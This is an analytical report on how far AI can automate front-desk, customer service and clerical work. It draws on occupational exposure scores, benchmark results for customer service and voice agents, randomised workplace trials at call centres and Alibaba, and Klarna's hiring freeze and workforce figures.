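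The models' scores differ much more in level than in how they rank occupations. At the agent stage, Claude's task scores averaged 47.1 and those of OpenAI's model averaged 40.9. A fourth model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged 27.3, and Dominski and colleagues left it out of the final score. Claude's average also fell from 47.1 to 32.6 when it rated whole tasks instead of subtasks. The order of occupations is therefore fairly reliable, but a rise of 41 points doesn't mean that AI can do another 41 percent of office work.

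Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three received the same description of what AI can do at each stage. According to that description, agents can't build trust or rapport. If customers turn out to be happy dealing with an AI receptionist, all three models will have underestimated exposure for the same reason.

Surveys of workers provide a more independent test. Dominski and colleagues compared their scores with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks a representative sample of Americans whether they use generative AI at work. Across 141 occupations, an average of 45 percent of workers used it. The correlation between an occupation's use of AI and its rise in exposure was 0.71, so the scores account for about half of the variation in use. The older Eloundou ratings did about as well, at 0.73. They date from March 2023, so later news about the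 job market can't have influenced them, as it might have influenced ratings that models produced in 2026.

The other half of the variation includes some large gaps for office work. Exposure rose by nearly the same amount for miscellaneous office support workers and software developers, but 44 percent of the office workers used AI, compared with 79 percent of the developers. Worker surveys also miss the kind of use most likely to replace staff. If an AI agent settles a billing question by itself, no worker will report having used AI for it.

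Usage records can capture automated systems, but only those that run on one company's products. About 30 percent of Claude's use comes from computing occupations, which account for 4 percent of US jobs. Women hold nearly nine in ten receptionist jobs but made up only 12 percent of respondents in the survey Anthropic linked to its usage data. Anthropic's measure also misses call centres that use other companies' models, so it may well understate how much clerical work AI already does. Microsoft's data come from a different group of users, but Tomlinson and colleagues warn that their scores depend strongly on the 0.05 percent threshold and work better for comparing occupations than for measuring absolute levels.

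The June 2026 survey gives another reason to think observed exposure is too low. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than their occupations' observed exposure but lower than their theoretical exposure. The respondents used Claude regularly, so they may have had an unusually high opinion of it.

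People in their first year of work also put the share about 10 percentage points higher than people with at least 15 years' experience did. This fits the theory that beginners do more of the codified work. The published scores can't show such a difference. Dominski and colleagues similarly argue that younger workers tend to do a narrower set of tasks, so the same score can mean something different for them.

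### Exposure and job losses

None of these scores measures whether people lose their jobs. Anthropic found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth in occupations with higher observed exposure. Projected growth between 2024 and 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure, so an occupation with 70 percent exposure would be projected to grow about 4 points less than one with none. The Eloundou ratings alone showed no such relationship, which suggests that usage records add information. But the comparison is with a forecast, and the bureau's forecasts for office work have missed by wide margins before.

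Occupations with high exposure scores can have very different outcomes, depending on demand and on what employers do with the remaining tasks. Exposure rose more for programmers than for customer service representatives, but the decline in young workers that Dominski and colleagues found in exposed occupations came mainly from office and customer service jobs.

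## Tests of AI agents on desk, phone and scheduling tasks

Exposure scores are based on descriptions of tasks. Researchers can also test an AI agent on the task itself, and since 2024 they have built many such tests, known as benchmarks, for customer service and office work. The best agents now complete more than 80 percent of ordinary requests to change an order, but they do much worse when a request involves long policies, messy files or an upset customer.

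### How a customer service test works

Most of these tests follow the design of τ-bench (tau-bench), which Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, released in June 2024. A language model plays the customer and follows private instructions, such as to return one of two lamps. The agent gets a written policy, a database of orders or reservations, and tools for reading and changing that database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, the agent passes only if the two are identical and its replies contained all the information the customer needed. An agent fails if it returns both lamps, or if it promises a refund but never records it.

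Checking the database catches errors that a reader of the conversation would miss. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen AI systems on 555 tasks involving customer records. In 650 runs, the agent's replies passed but the run failed the full check. One agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice and gave the customer 310 loyalty points instead of 155, although its replies were fine.

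Companies have no answer key for real conversations, so some use a second language model to judge the transcripts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found that such a judge agreed with the database check only 56.2 percent of the time. It also approved at least 10 of 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. Success rates that companies calculate this way are therefore not comparable to benchmark scores.

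The benchmarks themselves have faults. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. Sierra's new version, described in *τ³-Bench*, includes corrections. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) shows that simulated customers also behave differently from people. Many cooperate and never change their minds, which probably makes the agents score higher than they would with real callers.

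Some tests have also become too easy to separate the best models. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, the agent has to guide customers through steps on their own phones. *DuplexWorld* (2026) reports that early agents scored 18 to 25 points lower when guiding a customer than when acting alone. Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 99.3 percent on these tasks, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*.

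### Success once and success every time

A company that automates refunds needs the agent to get them right every time. The usual measure of this is Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

Pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 0.9^8, or 43 percent, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Some papers misdefine this measure, pass^k, which is the chance of succeeding in all k attempts. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026), for example, describes it as the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts. That is pass@k, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt, and would be almost 100 percent for this agent over eight attempts.

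The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that an agent always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other ten. Its average success rate is still 90 percent, and its Pass^8 is also 90 percent. An employer could safely automate the 90 tasks if it could identify them in advance.

AI agents fail more often on some tasks than others, but their results also vary when they repeat the same task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 percent of attempts and completed 47.5 percent of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 0.03 percent of them all 20 times, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, was more erratic, completing 89 percent of the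 tasks at least once but only 11 percent every time.

Escalation depends on spotting difficult cases before the agent makes a mistake. One way is to have the agent state its confidence and hand low-confidence cases to a person. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' stated confidence predicts success, how consistent agents are, and how well they cope with rephrased requests and software faults. Across 15 models, it found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

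### Answering routine questions

A system that answers customers' questions has to find the right document, apply it to the customer's case and recognise when no document covers that case. A question about breakfast hours requires one short page, while a bank customer who disputes a charge and also wants a higher credit limit may need an answer that combines several policies.

Sierra's *τ-knowledge* tests the difficult end of this range. The agent works for a fictional bank with 698 documents, and an average task requires information from about 19 of them and nine or ten uses of software tools. The best model completed 25.5 percent of the tasks in March 2026. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 percent, but it completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks on all four attempts. Even agents given the right documents at the start completed only about 40 percent of tasks in the March tests, so finding the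 documents was only part of the problem. Newer models do better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3 percent in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 just behind.

These tasks also require changes to accounts, so the scores probably understate how well agents answer simple questions. Some agents failed by doing too much, such as filing a fraud dispute for a customer who needed only a replacement card.

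Employees still have to write the documents, keep them current and answer questions the documents don't cover. Mistakes can be hard to notice because a wrong answer leaves no trace in the database. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

### Changing an order or a booking

An agent that changes an order has to identify the customer, ask for missing details, get confirmation, make the change and report the result. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare agents using much the same stages in *When Agents Look the Same*.

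Agents do best on online shopping tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 91.6 percent of the retail tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench. On the harder retail tasks that Li and colleagues designed, Kimi-K3 succeeded on 82 percent of attempts, Claude Opus 5 on 81 percent and GPT-6 Astra on 72 percent.

Travel and hotel bookings are harder. In the same study, GPT-5.4 had the best score, 68 percent, and Claude Opus 5 scored 50 percent. The agent has more rules to apply, because the booking policy is almost four times as long as the retail policy. It also has more chances to make a mistake, because an average booking task takes 8.8 actions, compared with 4.4 in retail.

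About 80 percent of failures in the study happened because agents recovered poorly from a problem, such as a search that found no matching record. Some agents carried on as if the failed step had worked, whereas a new clerk would probably ask a colleague.

Agents also make errors when a request includes conditions or when its steps depend on each other. Chen and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise. The sequence of steps can also matter, because one change to an order may make a later change impossible. The researchers added a second check before each change, but only for requests with such conflicts. The check improved results on those requests in all three retail set-ups they tried, but its effect across all requests was mixed.

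Agents leave work unfinished more often than they break rules. On the 165 CRM-Agent-Bench tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2 percent of trials but completed the whole task in only 66.8 percent. General customer support was the hardest of the nine business areas, with an average success rate of 56 percent and a best score of 68 percent. Employees would have to find and finish the incomplete cases, which would reduce the savings from automation.

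Running all 555 tasks cost $16.12 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, or about three cents each, and $191 with Claude Opus 5, or about 34 cents each. These figures exclude the cost of connecting the agent to company systems, checking its work and correcting its mistakes.

### Making appointments and handling calls

To book an appointment, an AI agent has to find out what the visit is for, choose a slot of the right length with the right person, record it and confirm the details. On the phone, it also has to recognize names and dates over a bad line and handle interruptions.

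Sierra's *τ-voice* turns 278 of the company's text tasks into phone calls. Software generates the caller's voice in various accents, then adds street noise and phone-line distortion. The best voice score rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026, when the best text agents scored about 85 percent on the same tasks. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer OpenAI voice system, GPT-Live-1, has since reached 84.7 percent in English, so speech is no longer much of a handicap on this test. However, the accents are synthetic, and recordings of real callers might be harder to understand.

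LiveKit's *Benchmarks* page, updated in August 2026, includes a direct test of front-desk work, with 100 calls to a hotel receptionist about bookings, cancellations, bills, restaurants and other guests' private information. Google's Gemma 4 31B passed 82 percent of them. LiveKit sells tools for building voice agents, so it has an interest in good results.

Callers often change their minds or ask something else partway through a call. He et al. tested five commercial voice agents on everyday tasks in areas such as travel, shopping and household management. In one version, the caller made five requests and added a sixth while the agent was still working. The agents reported the result of the sixth request in 75 to 100 percent of calls, but gave all six results in only 50 to 75 percent. In another version, the caller interrupted with a question while the agent was reading out a list. Every agent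 answered the question, but GPT-Live-1 then returned to the list 90 percent of the time, while OpenAI's Realtime 2 never did. If an agent doesn't return to the list, a patient who interrupts appointment instructions to ask about parking could miss being told not to eat beforehand.

None of these benchmarks covers a medical clinic, so hotel and travel bookings are only a rough guide to clinic scheduling. The right appointment length depends on the medical problem, some visits require a referral, and a caller who mentions chest pain needs urgent help. A useful trial at a clinic would measure how many patients got the right appointment and arrived prepared, and how many urgent calls reached a nurse. Counting calls that ended without a transfer would be a poor substitute, because callers who gave up would count as successes.

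### Checking people in

Check-in combines record keeping with tasks that require a person or machine on site. Much of it was automated before generative AI because customers already have a booking and the steps rarely vary.

At check-in, an airline matches the passenger to a reservation, checks travel documents on international flights, collects any baggage fees and issues a boarding pass. By the early 2000s, airlines were letting passengers do much of this at kiosks or on the web, and boarding passes on phones later replaced many paper ones. Passengers now print their own bag tags at many airports. Staff deal with missing visas, cancelled connections, overweight bags and passengers who need assistance.

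Hotels also have to check the guest's identity, authorise a payment card, assign a clean room and hand over a key. A kiosk can dispense a key card, and some chains let guests open the door with their phones. Difficult cases include declined cards, rooms that aren't ready, and guests whose names don't match their bookings. A guest who arrives after midnight to find the hotel full needs someone with the authority to pay for a room elsewhere.

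Clinics need a patient's identity, insurance details, medical history and consent, and often a payment. Patients can fill in the forms at home or on a tablet in the waiting room, but some can't read the forms or use the tablet. Others have lapsed insurance, and a few arrive too ill to wait. A check-in tablet records only what the patient enters, but a receptionist may also notice that the patient is struggling to breathe.

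The effect on staffing depends on the busiest hours and on how long the remaining cases take. Suppose 120 hotel guests arrive between 3 and 6 p.m. and each takes four minutes at the desk. That is 480 minutes of work in a 180-minute period, so the hotel needs three clerks. If 60 percent of the guests check in by phone, 48 still come to the desk. These guests are more likely to have problems, so suppose they take six minutes each. The hotel now needs two clerks in the afternoon instead of three, but it still needs one at night.

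The effect of kiosks and apps on hotel clerk jobs is hard to see in employment totals, because those totals also change with travel. A better test would compare staff hours per guest at similar hotels that adopted mobile check-in at different times.

Generative AI adds less to hotel self-check-in than to phone calls, since a guest with a valid booking needs only a few taps. It could explain a rejected payment or answer questions in the guest's own language, but it can't inspect a damaged passport or calm guests in a crowded lobby.

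### Entering data and filling in forms

To enter data, a system has to read a document, match each item to the right field, notice anything missing or contradictory, and save the record. Unlike scripted software robots, language models can handle a handwritten note or an invoice in an unfamiliar format.

Agents still struggle with messy collections of files. ShellBench, released in November 2026 by the OpenClaw Foundation, gives agents short requests and a workspace of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs. On average, even agents using the leading models fail to finish four tasks in ten, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*.

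An agent can operate office software through the screen, as a clerk would, when it has no direct connection to the software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists online forms, customer records and calendars among the work the model can do this way. Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes.

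Scores are lower for office processes with many steps. EnterpriseOps-Gym tests these across eight areas of business, and Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports 35.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 22.0 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Noeri sells specialised AI systems and reports 50.4 percent for one of its own, at about two cents per task. The company's comparison may favour its product, but it suggests that training a cheaper model for one kind of office work can be worthwhile.

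Software that scores low on completing whole tasks may still be able to automate data entry. If it gets each of a form's 30 fields right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent, only 74 percent of forms will be free of errors. But the employer has the originals and can compare totals, reject impossible dates and send doubtful fields to a clerk. One person could then check the work of a system that replaces several data-entry clerks. Checking is harder on a live phone call, where the customer may hear a wrong answer before anyone can correct it.

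### Handling complaints

Handling a complaint requires an agent to work out what happened, respond to the customer's frustration and choose a fair remedy. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 2,500 scenarios built from real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery companies. The simulated customer starts with a partial account and reveals more depending on how the agent responds. A language model then rates the treatment of the customer, the process and the outcome, each from 1 to 5.

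GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best overall. On hotel complaints, GPT-5 averaged 3.1 for how it treated the customer, 3.3 for the process and 3.9 for the outcome. Agents often offered compensation before they understood the problem. They did substantially better when they received the full story at the start, so a large part of their weakness was failing to ask the right questions.

Some of these problems can be fixed with guidance on how to handle a complaint, which raised GPT-5's average rating from 3.45 to 3.92 in a further experiment. Most of the models in the study are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5 itself was the main judge, although Ng and colleagues also compared its ratings with those of other models and people.

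Even a skilled AI agent needs limits on how much money it can give away. Employees have to decide cases that the policy doesn't cover or where the company may be at fault. Some customers will also want an apology from a person.

### The tasks in order

The table ranks the tasks from most to least automatable. The order is a judgement based on the test results, what older machines already do, and how easily an employer can catch a mistake. Some tasks appear twice because their simple and difficult versions differ so much.

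| Task | Reason for its place | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check-in with a valid booking | Kiosks and phones already do it, with few choices to make | Help for people who can't use the machine |
| 2. Data entry from standard forms | Older software does much of it, and employers can check entries against the originals | Unclear or contradictory entries |
| 3. Questions with a published answer | The agent needs few documents and changes no records | Keeping the documents correct |
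| 4. A simple change to an order | The best agents succeed more than 80 percent of the time, but errors can cost money | Failed searches and unfinished changes |
| 5. A simple appointment by phone | Voice agents have improved quickly, but the benchmarks leave out clinics | Urgent cases and unclear requests |
| 6. A booking change with several parts | Long policies and dependent steps lower success to 68 percent at best in one study | Conflicting instructions and exceptions to policy |
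| 7. Paperwork spread across emails, receipts and calendars | Leading agents fail to finish about four tasks in ten | Finding missing items and checking the result |
| 8. Complaints | Agents often offer money before they understand the problem | Judging fault, approving unusual remedies, apologising |
| 9. Check-in when something has gone wrong | It can require physical presence, discretion and authority all at once | Most of the task |

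A new clerk can learn most of the tasks near the top in the first few weeks, while those near the bottom depend more on experience. If employers automate in this order, the remaining front-desk jobs will be harder for a beginner to do.

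## Experiments in customer service workplaces

Benchmarks test AI agents on simulated customers, but a few companies have let researchers study AI among their own customer service staff. Some studies assigned the AI to staff at random, and others compared staff who got it early with those who got it later. Tools that suggested replies mostly helped the weakest staff, while an AI agent that handled customers alone saved time but lowered customer ratings. None of the studies measured AI's effect on how many people a company employed, and the systems they tested date from 2020 to 2025.

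### Assistants that suggest replies

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support representatives for a large American company that sells software to small businesses. Most of them worked in the Philippines. Their chats averaged about 40 minutes, and they spent much of that time diagnosing the customer's problem. An AI assistant built on a version of OpenAI's GPT read each chat, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Representatives could ignore its suggestions, and on average they followed 38 percent of them.

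The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. Staff got it at different times, largely because only two people ran the required training and licences were limited. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. The assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by about 15 percent, or 0.30 from an average of 1.97. Chats got shorter, representatives handled more of them at once, and customer satisfaction did not clearly change.

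Nearly all the gain went to weaker and newer staff. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more problems per hour, and the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Representatives who had the assistant from their first day reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, a level that took others eight to ten months. The best staff became slightly worse at resolving problems and satisfying customers, perhaps because the suggestions distracted them. (News reports often give the gains as 14 percent overall and 34 percent for novices. Those figures come from a 2023 version of the study.)

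Representatives kept some of their improvement during outages of the AI assistant, especially if they had used it for longer. They had apparently learned from it, which is evidence against the fear that beginners who rely on AI never learn the job.

Managers decided who got access first, so the order wasn't random. To check whether this affected the result, the researchers used the date each person's team first got access, and found a larger effect. A pilot in August 2020 randomised access among about 50 people, but the researchers could identify only the 22 who got the tool. Compared with other colleagues, those 22 improved by about as much as staff in the main study. The 15 percent estimate is therefore fairly reliable for this company and this early system.

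The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a larger, fully randomised trial for four weeks in January and February 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 representatives, all with less than a year in the job. About half got an assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Chats lasted about eight minutes, and representatives usually had two or three open at once.

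The average gains were much smaller here. Access to the assistant cut the time to identify the problem by about 8 percent but shortened the whole chat by only 1 percent. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Representatives used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats, and the estimated effects of using one are roughly four times as large as those of having access. The assistant also didn't change what representatives were allowed to offer, so they still couldn't give refunds to customers who didn't qualify.

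The effects again depended on skill. Access to the tool raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of staff with the lowest ratings before the trial. It lowered ratings by 0.28 points among the top fifth, and slightly more of their customers came back. Top performers who used the tool seem to have spent more time in other chats and kept customers waiting longer.

I would not take the size of these differences at face value.

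The ranking uses ratings from the four weeks before the trial, when each representative received only about 33 on average. Some people therefore landed in the bottom fifth through bad luck and would have improved without the tool. A comparison with equally ranked staff in the control group should remove this effect. But the estimated gain of 0.81 is almost the same as the raw rise among bottom-fifth staff with the tool, from 2.18 to 2.98, which would mean that the bottom fifth of the control group didn't improve.

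Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, found that an AI assistant at a meal delivery company improved the mood of staff who worked only in chat, especially newer staff and weaker performers. It worsened the mood of staff who also worked in other channels, apparently because their work outside chat now seemed worse by comparison.

### An AI agent that answers customers itself

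In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that both chatted with customers and carried out the task. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats by 647 representatives on Taobao, the company's main shopping site. The representatives were remote gig workers paid by the chat. For two weeks, everyone worked without the agent. For the next 17 days, 302 randomly chosen representatives supervised the agent, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves.

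The agent took only standardised requests, which made up 5.8 percent of chats. A representative could watch each of these chats and take over at any time. A monitoring program also escalated a chat if the problem was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Representatives who had the agent handled all other chats from start to finish.

Across all chats, duration fell by about 3 percent, with no significant change in ratings or in repeat contacts within seven days. Eligible chats became about 15 percent shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points out of five. The rate of repeat contacts after these chats rose by 2.3 percentage points. That increase wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis, which used daily data, but the researchers found a significant increase when they used hourly data. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that the agent left somewhat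 more problems unsolved.

The chats that the agent never handled improved slightly, becoming about 2 percent shorter and receiving ratings 0.09 points higher. Representatives switched away from them less often, which suggests that they gave these customers some of the attention the agent had freed up. Pay may also have contributed, because Wang and colleagues describe representatives as earning a quality bonus for these chats but being paid only by volume for the eligible ones.

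### When people had to step in

The agent finished only 35 percent of its 11,069 chats without help. Few chats were eligible for the agent, so it handled about 2 percent of all chats alone. Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats to a similar one handled by a representative in the control group. The table shows the differences. The study gives durations in log points, a unit of proportional change that is close to one percent only when changes are small, so they are converted to percentages here. For example, a fall of 64.6 log points is a fall of 48 percent.

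| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program escalated a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program escalated a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Representative chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

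Representatives recovered well from technical failures, though this took extra time. They did much worse with frustrated customers. After taking over these chats, they sent fewer messages (8.9 on average, compared with 10.0 in technical cases) and made less effort to ask questions or propose solutions. Wang and colleagues think the representatives saw little hope of winning the customer back, since the program usually detected the frustration late in the chat. Representatives who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier and got better results.

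This comparison is weaker than the trial as a whole because nobody randomised which chats went wrong. A customer who lost patience with the agent may have been angry about a late parcel from the start, while the matched customer in the control group was calm. Some of the 0.93-point drop could reflect differences like this, but the overall drop of 0.41 points doesn't have this problem.

Better escalation would also have fixed only part of the drop in ratings, because about two-thirds of the drop, weighted by the number of chats, came from chats that the agent finished alone. Those customers came back no more often than others, so they may have disliked how the agent communicated more than the solution it gave them.

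Wang and colleagues consider making supervising the AI a separate job. Specialists might notice customers' frustration sooner, but they would spend their days with people the AI had already failed to help, and could become less familiar with ordinary cases. The job would suit beginners badly, since they usually learn on ordinary cases. AI agents have improved greatly on benchmarks since 2024, so humans would probably have to step in less often with a current one.

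### Why the results for novices differ

Novices also gained most from call-centre training in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by the German labour ministry. It followed 147 staff at a large Western European asset manager during 2023. Non-generative AI software labelled the topic, pauses and wording of every call. Only the trainers saw the results, which they used in regular one-to-one sessions. They had previously based their feedback on three calls per person.

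Four of the five teams started using the system in May or July, and the fifth served as a comparison. Average handling time fell by about a minute, or 9 to 10 percent. It fell by 17 percent for newer staff, who put callers on hold less, and by 7 percent for longer-serving staff, who used fewer filler words. The company didn't randomise the order in which teams started, and the comparison team had many more experienced people, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Alibaba.

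*AI Assistance, Employee Creativity, and Job Performance* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2021) found that skilled staff gained most from a chatbot's help in a telemarketing experiment. The experiment, presented more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, randomly assigned 3,144 potential customers to all-human teams or to teams in which a chatbot made the opening pitch and passed on only serious prospects. According to a Temple University summary, the Translational Research Center's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025), staff with the chatbot answered 2.33 times as many questions outside its training, and credit card sales nearly doubled. Top staff welcomed the harder conversations, while weaker staff struggled to keep up and often felt stressed. Only 40 sales staff took part, so the comparison between skill levels is based on few people.

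Differences in what the AI did probably explain most of the contrast. An assistant or a better-informed trainer gives novices knowledge they lack. The telemarketing chatbot took the easy part of the job and left people with the hard part. Autor and Thompson's model predicts that a job will demand more expertise in this case. Alibaba's agent divided the work similarly, taking the standard requests.

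The studies also define skill and success differently. Everyone in Alibaba's assistant trial was fairly new, so its "top performers" were talented beginners, and their decline is weak evidence about veterans. These workers also identified problems faster even as their ratings fell, so a study that measured only speed would have found that they benefited. The type of chat could matter as well. A good suggestion can save a long search in a 40-minute technical conversation, but there is less time to save in a short chat about a return, and switching between several customers can use up the time gained.

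### AI interviewers for entry-level jobs

One large experiment followed people into entry-level customer service jobs, but it tested AI in recruitment. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for such jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice system, or their choice of the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The main comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660 applicants, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. The trial's registration lists a start date of March 2025, so the AI system is much newer than those in the other studies.

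Recruiters offered jobs to 8.70 percent of applicants interviewed by a person and 9.73 percent of those interviewed by the AI, a relative increase of 12 percent. Applicants in the AI group were also 17 percent more likely to start a job and stay at least a month. A 2026 version of the study found no decline in the productivity of those hired. The AI covered more of the required topics, which may have given recruiters better information. It had technical trouble in 7 percent of interviews, and 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study.

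These results don't show that AI creates entry-level jobs. Recruiters approved anyone who met a set standard, and more applicants met it when AI did the interviews. But the companies that needed staff presumably had the same number of posts to fill either way, so a higher pass rate would let recruiters fill them from a smaller pool of applicants.

### Why higher productivity doesn't reveal later hiring

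A 15 percent rise in output per worker can increase or reduce hiring, depending on how much demand grows. If the number of customer problems stays the same, a company with 100 representatives would need only 87. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 percent of call-centre staff leave each year. At that rate, the company would replace only 47 of the 60 representatives who leave in the year it shrinks.

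Better retention can also reduce openings for applicants without eliminating any jobs. The assistant in the study made representatives less likely to leave, especially new ones. If it reduced annual departures from 60 to 50 in the example, the company would hire ten fewer people a year while keeping all 100 posts.

Randomising workers inside one company can't detect any of these effects, because staff with and without the tool share an employer, a budget and a recruitment department. If managers respond to the tool by freezing recruitment, the freeze affects both groups, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The trials were also short, and Alibaba gave its AI systems to all staff the day after each one ended, which left no control group for a longer comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their data don't cover total demand for labour or the skills of new hires.

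A trial that measured hiring would have to randomise AI among employers, or among call centres that make their own staffing decisions. One group could get an assistant, another an AI agent, and a third neither, for at least a year or two. Researchers would need to record pay, the number of customer contacts, and hires and departures by age and experience. They would also need to count staff at outside contractors, because a company can cut those jobs without changing its own payroll.

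*Mapping AI into Production* shows that researchers can randomise whole companies. They gave some of 515 fast-growing startups information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and those startups found 44 percent more uses for it. A hiring trial might need a similar number of employers. For the usual standards of statistical reliability (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about

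n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

employers, where σ is the standard deviation of hiring growth across employers and δ is the effect to detect. If σ is 40 percentage points and AI reduces hiring by 10 points, that means 256 employers per group. Detecting a 5-point reduction would take four times as many.

Even this design could give misleading results if the employers compete with each other. A company with AI might win customers from one without it and hire staff to serve them, while its rival cuts jobs. The trial would then show AI raising employment, although the jobs had only moved from one company to the other. To measure the effect on all applicants, researchers would have to randomise whole markets, so that competing employers either all got AI or all went without it.

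## Company deployments, reversals and employers' stated plans

Companies' announcements and accounts sometimes indicate whether managers hire fewer people after automating work, which trials inside one company can't measure. At Klarna, a Swedish payments company, an AI assistant took over most customer chats, and the company used fewer outside contractors and hired fewer people. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 redundancies because of a voice bot and withdrew them a month later. Such cases have no control group, and most of the people describing them are promoting a product or defending a decision. Surveys cover far more employers, but their results conflict on whether entry-level hiring is falling.

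### Klarna's contractors and its hiring freeze

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. The assistant handled two-thirds of customer chats and did the work of 700 full-time agents, according to CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, an interview with chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski. This reduced the number of agents Klarna needed from about 3,000 on average to about 2,300. The agents worked for large outside customer service providers rather than for Klarna.

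The assistant therefore handled two-thirds of the chats but saved only about 23 percent of the labour. If agents had handled only chats, those that moved to the assistant would have had to be about 15 percent as long as the rest. More likely, agents also spent much of their time on the phone. Either way, the share of contacts an AI system handles can be much larger than the share of jobs it replaces.

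It is unclear what happened to the people who did that work. The contractors could have dismissed them, moved them to other clients or hired fewer replacements. At the 60 percent annual turnover that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, the contractors could have cut 700 posts without dismissing anyone by hiring 1,100 people that year instead of 1,800.

Klarna also stopped hiring for its own offices in October 2023. Fortune (2024) reported the following August that the company was still hiring engineers but leaving most other vacancies unfilled, and that it planned no layoffs. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that Siemiatkowski had won employees over by promising that some of the productivity gains would go into their pay. This gave existing staff a reason to support a freeze that potential recruits had no say in.

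Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* breaks down its employees by age:

| Age | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or under | 775 | 474 | −39% |
| 31 to 50 | 2,594 | 2,268 | −13% |
| Over 50 | 53 | 53 | 0% |
| All employees | 3,422 | 2,795 | −18% |

During the year, 740 people left. The headcounts imply that Klarna hired between about 110 and 170, or roughly one for every five departures. (The range reflects two slightly different opening headcounts in the report.)

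The number of young staff at Klarna could have fallen this steeply without the company singling them out. If it had hired nobody, young employees had left at the company's average rate of 22 percent, and a fifth of the rest had turned 31, it would have ended the year with about 484 people aged 30 or under, close to the actual 474. When a company stops hiring, its youngest age group shrinks fastest even if it treats everyone alike, because nobody replaces the employees who grow out of that group.

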